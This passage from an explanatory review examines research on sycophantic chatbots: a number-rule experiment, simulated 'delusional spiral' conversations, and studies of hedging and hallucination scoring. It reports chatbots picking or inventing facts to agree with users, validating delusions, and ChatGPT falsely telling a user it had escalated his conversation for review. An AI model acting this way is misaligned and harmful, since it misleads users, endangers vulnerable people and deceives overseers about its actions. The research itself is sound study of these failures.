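| Broad | One of the 5, by chance | 10 | 10/11 (91%) |
| Broad | One of the other 45 | 90 | 0 |

The average credence in the narrow rule is:

(110 × 10/11 + 90 × 0) / 200 = 0.5

After a second triple, 101 of the 200 users are 99 per cent sure of the narrow rule and the other 99 have ruled it out, so their average confidence in it is still 0.5, where it began. Everyone has gone from undecided to certain or nearly certain, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. If the broad rule is true, about half of them are nearly certain of the wrong rule, whereas with an unbiased source only about 2 of the 200 would still believe it.

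The general proof works the same way. In Bayes' rule, the user divides by p(*d*), the overall probability she gave the example before seeing it. Across all users, the chatbot produces each example with exactly that probability, because it draws examples from their guesses and their guesses follow their beliefs. The two quantities cancel when the new beliefs are averaged:

Σ p(*d*) × [p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) / p(*d*)] = p(*h*) × Σ p(*d* | *h*) = p(*h*)

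The sums run over all possible examples, and the last one equals 1.

This proof assumes that users who are 60 per cent sure of a rule name it 60 per cent of the time, and likewise for other levels of confidence. If users always named their favourite instead, the result would be worse, because the average belief would move towards whichever guess was most popular at the start, whether or not it was right. For example, if all 200 users began 60 per cent sure of the narrow rule, they would all name it and be more than 99 per cent sure of it after seeing two confirming triples.

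The argument also extends to repeated conversations with a rational user, as long as she never suspects how the chatbot picks its examples.

### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to guess a rule about triples of numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, wrote down what they thought the rule was, and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). Everyone saw 2-4-6 first and then only two more triples, and they couldn't propose any themselves. An answer counted as correct only if it required even numbers and nothing else.

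All participants talked with GPT-5.1, but its instructions differed between five groups. The confirming chatbot picked triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". The disconfirming chatbot picked triples that fitted the rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. In the random group, the triples came from a fixed list of random even numbers. The default chatbot had no instructions about which triples to pick. The agreeable chatbot had none either, but was told to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

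| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the agreeable chatbot, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule, twice the default rate, but the difference is only about six people and could easily be chance. The results show no sign that praise made people less likely to find the rule, which fits the evidence from political conversations that one-sided facts matter more than a warm tone.

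### A return to doubt

The random group's confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points, so it must have averaged at least 57 at the start and 43 or lower at the end. Participants based that initial confidence on a single triple, which fits any number of rules.

In the conspiracy experiments, a rating of 10 meant disbelief. Here, participants rated their own best guess out of countless possible rules, so someone who rated it 10 indicated that they had no answer they trusted. That is close to suspending judgement, and it was the right response for the roughly 70 per cent who hadn't found the rule.

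Some people who had found the rule probably also came to doubt it. If their confidence had not changed, everyone else's would have had to fall by about 81 points on average to produce the figure for the group. That would be possible only if the others had started out at least 81 per cent sure on average. The random triples may therefore have made people who were right doubt their answer more than they should have.

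Most people in the random group gave up their first guess without finding the right rule. If the numbers go up to 100, there are 125,000 triples of even numbers, and only 48 of them increase by 2. A single random triple would therefore almost certainly rule out "increases by 2" but leave many other rules open. Seven in ten people in this group didn't discover the rule, but many of them had correctly stopped trusting a wrong answer, which the discovery rate doesn't measure.

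Confidence in the default group rose by only 5.4 points, so most of the 62-point gap between the default and random groups comes from the fall in the random group. It would be more accurate to say that people arrived too confident and the default chatbot gave them little reason to reconsider than to say, as Batista and Griffiths do, that sycophantic AI manufactures certainty. The chatbot may not have caused even the small rise, because people may become surer of an idea just by repeating it, and the experiment had no group that rated a guess three times without seeing new triples.

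Confirming triples also raised participants' confidence much less than that of the model's perfect reasoner. The confirming group gained 9.5 points, while the perfect reasoner went from 50 to 99 per cent after two such triples. Perhaps some participants sensed that the examples were too convenient, or had other rules in mind that fitted equally well.

### Contradicting the guess or ignoring it

The disconfirming chatbot was designed to show people that they were wrong, but only about half as many people found the rule with it as with random triples. Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned this comparison. The chatbot may have done worse because its examples let participants switch to a slightly broader rule that was also wrong. For example, the triple 2-8-14 breaks "increases by 2" but still goes up in equal steps.

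After learning that "add two" was wrong, Wason's student similarly proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that the gaps were equal, then that the same number was added each time. A random triple that fitted the real rule, such as 4-20-66, would have ruled out all of these at once.

The most useful source in the experiment gave examples that did not depend on the participant's guess. Even a chatbot that contradicts its user is responding to what the user said. If it addresses only the user's current guess, it may leave out evidence that would cast doubt on a whole family of similar guesses. Ruth might hear that milk is unlikely to be the cause and move on to cheese, without her night shifts ever coming up.

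### Weaknesses in the comparisons

The most direct test of the theory about discovery compared the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, and the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The default model did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, by 8.2 points, but only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided interval for that difference just includes zero. Batista and Griffiths had registered the predicted direction in advance, but they replaced their planned chi-square test with a permutation test, which they consider more cautious.

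The comparison between the default and random groups was exploratory, meaning it wasn't among the predictions registered beforehand. Researchers who look through many comparisons will sometimes find a large difference by luck. This one is hard to attribute to luck, because the gap is 23.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 13.2 to 34.0. The claim that random examples made discovery five times as likely is less certain, because only about six people in the default group succeeded. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11.

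More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the most confused, which would make the random group's discovery rate look too high. But if none of them had found the rule, the rate would still be about 25 per cent, and if their confidence had stayed level, the average fall in confidence would still be about 48 points. Some of them may have lost interest in the puzzle, which on Friedman's account is different from suspending judgement about it.

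Batista and Griffiths go too far when they say that the default model behaved "indistinguishably" from the confirming one. They counted the two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 points. That margin is too generous for rates of 6 and 8 per cent, and is wider than the 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming groups that they treat as a real difference. There is better evidence that the default and confirming groups were similarly confident, since they were only 4 points apart and the disconfirming and random groups were far below them.

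The comparison is also based on how participants did, which is indirect evidence of how the default model picked its triples. The model may have picked them to suit each participant's guess, or it may have offered everyone 8-10-12 because it is an obvious triple after 2-4-6. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same game with different guesses and seeing whether its triples change.

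If they do change, Batista and Griffiths suggest, the model may be reading a guess as a request to verify it, or may have learned from approval training that agreement earns higher ratings. It may also favour text that continues the user's story. Another possibility is that language models use the positive test strategy themselves. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests this by giving them a version of Wason's puzzle in which they propose the triples and announce the rule.

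### From number triples to ordinary questions

In *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, the AI critic Gary Marcus concludes from the experiment that "essentially anyone who uses a chatbot is at risk" and tells people who want the truth to go elsewhere. A five-minute number game can't support so broad a conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot can favour the user's side and still make people more accurate.

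The two results can both be right, because more than a third of the considerations that Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised were opposing ones. In the invented example, suppose the chatbot drew one triple in three from the true rule and the rest from the user's guess. Each triple would have a 30 per cent chance of refuting the guess, and about 83 per cent of users would see their guess refuted within five triples. A chatbot can therefore be quite sycophantic and still correct most users, if a single counterexample is decisive.

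Counterexamples are seldom decisive outside puzzles. If Ruth drank a glass of milk and didn't get a stomach ache, she would be a little less sure that milk causes her stomach aches, but she couldn't rule milk out, because she might have drunk less than usual that day. She would need many such days to rule it out, and a chatbot that mentioned only a few of them could leave her far too confident that milk was the cause.

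Batista and Griffiths don't know whether the effect would be stronger or weaker for political and social beliefs. People hold those beliefs more firmly than a guess about three numbers, so examples may change them less. But developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects, which could make the models more likely to agree. In some tasks, such as writing a story, the user wants the model to follow their idea.

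Participants had to write down a guess in every round, so nobody could answer "I don't know". This may have pushed people who would otherwise have kept an open mind to choose a rule, and it gave the chatbot a guess to agree with. In the model, a sycophantic source can't bias its examples until it has the user's guess. So if Ruth asked the broader question about her breakfasts without mentioning milk, she would also keep her suspicion from shaping the answer. The experiment had no group that kept its guesses private, so it doesn't show how much doing so would help.

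## Simulated conversations between a rational user and an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who began undecided. When every reply was sycophantic and the user didn't suspect it, she became at least 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in half of the conversations.

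The simulated users were mathematical models, so the results show what effects sycophancy can have under certain assumptions, not how often real people experience them. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better than those who didn't, and often stayed undecided when they had good reason to.

### The reported cases

Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family.

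Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi for his son. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that eight hours later he asked whether he was crazy. The question could have led him to reconsider, but ChatGPT complimented him, saying he sounded like someone asking "questions that stretch the edges of human understanding". Over the next 30 days he became convinced that he was close to a world-changing mathematical theory, and he tried to warn the US National Security Agency.

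The Human Line Project, a support group founded in Canada in 2025, had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. The count was 376 in April 2026, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, and 414 from 31 countries by May, according to a BBC report cited in Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"*. People report these cases themselves, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. The cases also vary. Michigan Public (2026) notes that people use terms such as "spirals" for both unhealthy emotional attachments and breaks with reality.

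### One round of conversation

The simulated conversation is about one question with two possible answers. In Chandra and colleagues' example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the true answer is "safe". Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time and says that they are safe the rest of the time.
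2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, such as what a new study found and how a child reacted to a flu jab. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may make it up. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous, and the two facts are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot would either report the reaction or claim that the study had found a link.

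The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot never tries to convince the user of a particular answer, and if she states the opposite opinion in the next round, a sycophantic reply will support that instead. (In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot drew a random example from those the user's guess predicted. Here it picks the most supportive fact.)

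Chandra and colleagues started the user at a credence of 0.5 and ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever she reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds.

### From undecided to 99 per cent

The first user in the simulations is naive, meaning that she takes every reply to be impartial. If vaccines were dangerous, a fact that favours danger would turn up with probability 3/5, and if they are safe, it turns up with probability 2/5. Each such fact therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each fact that favours safety divides them by 1.5. After hearing *n* more facts for danger than for safety, her odds are:

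odds = 1.5^*n*

Eleven more facts for danger give odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9 per cent. Twelve give about 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent, which is past the threshold.

An impartial chatbot rarely produces a lead of 12 in the wrong direction, because most facts support the true answer. A sycophantic one can do so easily, because each reply affects what the user says next. When her credence is 0.5, she is equally likely to voice either opinion. If she says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot supports her, her credence in that claim rises to 0.6, so she has a 60 per cent chance of saying it again. After five supporting replies in a row, that chance is 88 per cent.

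Chandra and colleagues found that spiralling became more common as π rose, and was significantly above the impartial rate even at π = 0.1. Their settings imply the following chances of spiralling for a naive user if the conversation had no time limit. Some of these chances are slightly lower if the conversation stops at 100 rounds.

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
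|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

When π is 1 and the chatbot may invent facts, its reports don't depend on the truth. Chandra and colleagues say that the user then ends up believing whichever opinion she first expressed, but under their settings this happens only about 74 per cent of the time.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the spiral into false belief "structurally guaranteed". This is wrong, because half of the naive users who talk to a fully sycophantic chatbot become sure of the truth instead. But they are right only by luck. Their evidence was as worthless as everyone else's, so they too should have stayed undecided. Judged by whether users stay undecided when they should, a fully sycophantic chatbot misleads nearly all naive users, and the spiralling rate counts only half of them.

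False facts can mislead people even without sycophancy, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above 0. If all its replies were random, about 23 per cent of naive users would become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with 50 per cent for the sycophantic chatbot. The difference comes from the feedback between the user's opinions and the chatbot's replies.

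### Selecting true facts

A sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts can still mislead the naive user by choosing between them. The chance that at least one of its two facts favours danger is:

1 − (3/5)² = 0.64

If a user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot will support her 64 per cent of the time, even though only 40 per cent of the facts do.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduces the naive user's highest risk from 50 to 15 per cent. But Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot only two facts to choose from, to keep the simulation simple. With ten facts, at least one would suggest danger 99.4 per cent of the time, so the chatbot would almost never have to contradict the user. People have written thousands of true things about vaccines, so preventing chatbots from inventing facts may protect users much less than the simulation suggests.

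### A user who expects sycophancy

Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were being sycophantic, and both kept spiralling. Checking is hard when the chatbot is the source. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it that the matter needed reporting to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and when Brooks asked whether that was true, it falsely said yes.

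Chandra and colleagues' informed user has a better method, watching how often the replies agree with her. She knows how impartial and sycophantic replies work but not how common each is, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. She then updates her beliefs about π and vaccines together.

If she knew that π was 0.5 and that the chatbot could invent facts, she would give agreement much less weight. The chatbot will agree with her with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if her stated opinion is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is wrong. An agreeing reply therefore multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and she would need 35 of them, instead of 12, to pass 99 per cent. A reply that contradicts her must be impartial, so it still divides her odds by 1.5.

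Because she doesn't know π, constant agreement also makes her more suspicious of the chatbot. If she gave the same opinion every time and the chatbot always agreed, her credence in that opinion would never rise above 60 per cent, however long they talked. She can become much surer than that only if the chatbot sometimes contradicts her, which convinces her that it is honest often enough for its agreement to count as evidence.

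With the chatbot that could invent facts, the informed user's rate of spiralling was significantly above the impartial rate when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but declined once π reached 0.6. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous to her than an extremely sycophantic one because she quickly notices extreme sycophancy.

When π was high, the informed user's average credence stayed near 0.5. She inferred that the chatbot's replies contained almost no information about vaccines, so she remained undecided. Knowing about sycophancy can therefore, in principle, help a user keep suspending judgement.

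The chatbot that reported only true facts misled the informed user more often than the one that could invent them, and her risk rose with π. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces of sycophancy. Another likely reason is that selected facts still carry information. If a fully sycophantic chatbot contradicts her, for example, she can infer that both of its facts went against her view. She is right to keep learning from such a source, but anyone who learns from unreliable evidence will sometimes end up confident and wrong. The spiralling rate doesn't measure how many more users became confident and right.

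Real users who notice sycophancy don't always discount it. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people became sceptical but others accepted it, including one who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Warning labels tested by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues reduced people's trust in an agreeing chatbot but barely changed how sure they were of being in the right. An awareness campaign would also leave people far less equipped than the simulated informed user, who knows exactly how the chatbot picks its replies and remembers all of them.

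### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to "Bayesian persuasion", an idea the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their example, a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

Suppose that 40 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 80 per cent likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would produce 40 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses a type of investigation that implicates all 40 guilty defendants and 10 of the 60 innocent ones. The judge knows this, and works out that 40 of the 50 implicated defendants, or 80 per cent, are guilty. The judge therefore convicts all 50, and the prosecutor gains ten convictions without deceiving anyone.

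The comparison also shows how limited this kind of persuasion is. If the judge required 99 per cent certainty, the prosecutor could add only one innocent defendant for every 99 guilty ones, and so none if there were only 40 guilty defendants.

The same limit applies to the informed user. She understands the chatbot accurately, so her confidence is well calibrated if π is equally likely to take any value. When she first becomes 99 per cent sure of an answer, she is wrong at most one time in 100. Averaged over all values of π, she therefore reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations. The rate can exceed 1 per cent at particular values of π, but the average is well below the 50 per cent for the naive user facing constant sycophancy.

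Chandra and colleagues are right that informing the user doesn't eliminate the risk. They argue that even small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". But the simulated rates depend on the chosen settings, so multiplying them by the number of ChatGPT users wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many people are affected.

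### If the user could say that she was undecided

The simulated user has to take a side in every round. At a credence of 0.5, she in effect tosses a coin and states the result as her opinion, which gives the chatbot something to agree with. Even expressions of doubt count as opinions. For example, Chandra and colleagues treat "My parents have always said that vaccines are dangerous, but I'm not so sure" as a statement that vaccines are safe. A real person who said this might well be suspending judgement.

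If the user could say "I'm undecided", the sycophantic chatbot would need a new rule for those turns, because its strategy is to support an opinion she has stated. It might simply report a fact at random. If it did so, but was otherwise fully sycophantic and free to invent facts, her risk of a spiral under the original settings would fall from 50 to about 29 per cent when she called herself undecided at any credence between 0.4 and 0.6. If she did so anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the risk would fall to about 8 per cent. By the time she voiced an opinion, she would usually have heard enough honest evidence to favour the true one.

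The chatbot might instead validate her indecision by alternating between facts for each side. This would also prevent a spiral, but her belief would stay near 0.5 indefinitely. An impartial chatbot, by contrast, would give her about 20 more facts for the truth than against it over 100 rounds, which would make her almost certain of the right answer.

Both rules would break the loop only while Ruth gave no opinion. People often say they are unsure and mention their suspicion anyway, as she might with milk. Sharma and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion made chatbots less accurate even when the user added that they weren't sure, so the chatbot may respond to the suspicion and ignore the doubt.

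### From simulated users to people

The results depend heavily on the starting credence of 0.5. Chandra and colleagues say that a higher initial belief in the truth lowers the rates of spiralling without changing the pattern, but this can't hold for every starting point. If a naive user began only 10 per cent sure that vaccines were dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot that could invent facts would make her 99 per cent sure in about one in 4,000 conversations, compared with about one in 1,000 for an impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot would mislead her less often because she would usually say that vaccines were safe, and it would agree.

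Few people start out 50 per cent sure that they live in a false universe, so the model doesn't explain well how a belief like Torres's begins. Part of the explanation may be that people keep bringing up ideas that excite them, even ones they think improbable. If a naive user gave an idea a one in 1,000 chance at first but raised it every time, 29 supporting replies would make her more than 99 per cent sure of it.

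Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is doubtful for their naive user, who reasons perfectly but trusts the chatbot completely, because a person who reasons less well but is warier of chatbots may be harder to mislead. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, confirming examples raised people's confidence far less than they would have raised the confidence of a perfect reasoner who trusted the source.

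A realistic value for π is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent, based on the SycEval study by Fanous and colleagues. But SycEval also counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one, and it didn't measure how often a chatbot picks facts to please its user.

A real chatbot's sycophancy may also change during a conversation, whereas π stays fixed. The Pulitzer Center describes a test in which Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, made his conversations with five chatbots progressively more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. If a chatbot becomes less sycophantic as a user's claims grow more extreme, the loop would weaken when it is most dangerous.

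The model leaves out praise, since only reported facts can change the simulated user's mind. Records of real delusional conversations suggest that praise plays a large part. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. Rathje and colleagues found no clear effect of validation without facts in short political conversations, but weeks of such praise may have a different effect, if only because it keeps someone talking.

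A model of perfect reasoning also can't represent someone whose reasoning is impaired by mania or psychosis. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, reports the case of a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. During eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became severely manic and believed that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. A single case can't show whether the conversations caused the mania or the mania led him to talk to ChatGPT so much. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study at one large medical centre in which 61 per cent of "AI psychosis" cases involved people having their first episode of psychosis.

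The simulated user also has nobody else to ask. Outside evidence could stop a spiral early on, but would have less effect later. The doctor in Ruth's example gave a verdict that changed her odds by a factor of four. A verdict that strong against a false belief would lower a person's credence in it from 50 to 20 per cent. If a chatbot had already raised their credence to 99.2 per cent, the same verdict would lower it only to 97 per cent, and they would need four such verdicts before they thought the belief more likely false than true. Someone who wrongly trusted a chatbot could therefore be slow to reopen a question without being stubborn, because they gave its earlier replies too much weight.

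## Chatbots that express doubt or decline to answer

If confident answers lead people to settle questions too early, a chatbot that expresses doubt when its answers are uncertain might help. People seem to rely less on answers that express doubt. In an experiment from November 2025, AI replies in a neutral tone moved people's beliefs by 15.6 points on a 100-point scale, while replies with hedges such as "I'm not sure" moved them by 10.6.

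However, someone who relies less on a chatbot may keep their earlier belief rather than leave the question open. Studies of hedging and similar remedies mostly measure trust, reliance and agreement, and seldom measure whether people stayed undecided.

### One reply in three tones

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Zekun Wu and colleagues asked 304 American participants to judge 24 claims each, half factual and half controversial opinions from Reddit. Participants marked their belief on a slider, read an AI's reply and set the slider again. The AI was always right on factual claims, although participants didn't know this. On opinions, it took the participant's side half the time.

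Each reply came in six versions, combining two levels of detail with three tones. Brief versions gave one fact and one source, while detailed versions gave at least two of each, plus statistics.

| Tone | Wording | Average move towards the AI's position (points) | Share of replies after which people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "I'm not sure" | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Neutral | No hedging or emphasis | 15.6 | 17.6% |
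| Emphatic | "Undoubtedly" | 13.2 | 17.5% |

More detail also made replies more persuasive, so detailed replies in the neutral tone changed beliefs most. Wu and colleagues call this tone "moderately confident", but it contained no hedging, so the experiment doesn't show that a little doubt makes a chatbot more convincing.

The language model used the neutral tone by default, so a chatbot may be most persuasive when nobody has adjusted its tone. Removing words like "undoubtedly" could make an emphatic chatbot more persuasive. The researchers estimated that adding facts and sources to a brief hedged reply made it 3.7 points more persuasive, while removing its hedges made it 5.8 points more persuasive. A developer who added "I'm not sure" to a chatbot's answers but also made them more detailed could therefore undo most of the reduction in persuasiveness.

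A lighter hedge, such as "probably", might still persuade people better than certainty does. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty raised people's trust, satisfaction and performance. People may therefore believe a chatbot more because it sometimes sounds unsure, which would be reasonable if it sounded unsure when it was more likely to be wrong.

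Tone had the most effect on participants who started near the middle of the scale, who were the most likely to be suspending judgement. But participants couldn't set the slider to 50, because the researchers wanted everyone to take a stance. An undecided person had to choose 49 or 51, and the analysis treated them as having a view. The smaller shift after hedged replies could mean that more people stayed undecided, or that more people with firm opinions ignored the AI. Counting how many people finished between 40 and 60 after each tone would help to tell these explanations apart.

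### Where the doubt appears

Wu and colleagues cite two earlier studies of what people do after a chatbot hedges. In one, people were more likely to check the information themselves when a reply included phrases such as "I'm not sure". In the other, first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. Checking is a better sign than ignoring the chatbot that a person has kept the question open, because it shows that they still want to know the answer.

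A chatbot's interface can also show uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty information about the whole answer, about the relationships it describes, and about individual tokens (words or parts of words). Information about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Token-level information didn't lower their confidence, and it made them agree with the AI more. Perhaps marking a few words as doubtful made the rest seem reliable.

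Information about relationships also lowered people's confidence, but they clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They reported relying more on the AI, including on what it told them about its own uncertainty. McGrath's distinction between agnosticism and inquiry applies here, because these participants became less confident while doing less to find out the answer. If the study had used only a confidence slider, this display would have seemed successful.

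A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help Ruth decide which ones to doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks of using AI for health information lowered their trust in it. Their confidence in deciding when to use it stayed high and did not differ significantly from that of people who received no warning. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even simulated users who knew about sycophancy sometimes became sure of a falsehood.

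Records of real conversations won't easily show whether any of these methods keeps users undecided. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, such records show what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs. A user who stops asking about milk may have made up her mind, lost interest or gone to see a doctor.

### Why models rarely say "I don't know"

Language models hedge little unless asked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research showing that they tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In one study it covers, models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were. In another, they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a false sense of certainty could do the most harm.

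Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

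Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns more on average (0.05 points) than a blank. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one might score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

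### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

The alternative is to take points away for wrong answers. A right answer still earns one point and a blank earns nothing, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the test's designer chooses. If the probability that an answer is right is *p*, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

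With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 0.5/0.5 = 1 point. A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right should answer, because it gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. Participants in the film experiments faced the same rule, with each point worth 10 cents, and withheld somewhat more answers when money was at stake.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model is 60 per cent confident, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2, so it should answer.

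The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The last three columns of the table show the models' scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
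| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was not due to having less knowledge, since it got 21.8 per cent right when both models were instructed to make their best guess, while o4-mini got 20.2 per cent.

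Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On ordinary questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

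The models were still overconfident when told the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank. Developers have since replaced these models, but the result suggests that asking a chatbot to answer only when it is sure may have a limited effect. Ruth could tell hers to name a cause only if it was at least 75 per cent confident, and it might still name one when it was less confident than that.

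### When the model abstains and the user doesn't

Users don't necessarily suspend judgement when a model declines to answer. Ruth might read "I don't know" and keep blaming milk, or get an answer from another chatbot. She could also stay undecided after a confident reply if she had reason to distrust it.

Abstention removes one cause of false belief. Someone who believed every answer in the SimpleQA test would get 208 false beliefs per 1,000 questions from GPT-5-mini and 768 from o4-mini, but would also get 46 fewer true ones from GPT-5-mini. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show what people would do with the 632 questions per 1,000 that GPT-5-mini left unanswered.

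The reason for abstaining also matters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that the answer to some questions can't be determined because information is unavailable, a small model can't reason well enough, or the question is ambiguous. Depending on the reason, the user may need to wait for evidence, ask a better source or add a detail. If a chatbot told Ruth only that it didn't know whether milk was to blame, she might conclude that nobody could find out. It would help her more by saying that milk and night shifts both fit her symptoms and that the breath test could help to decide between them.

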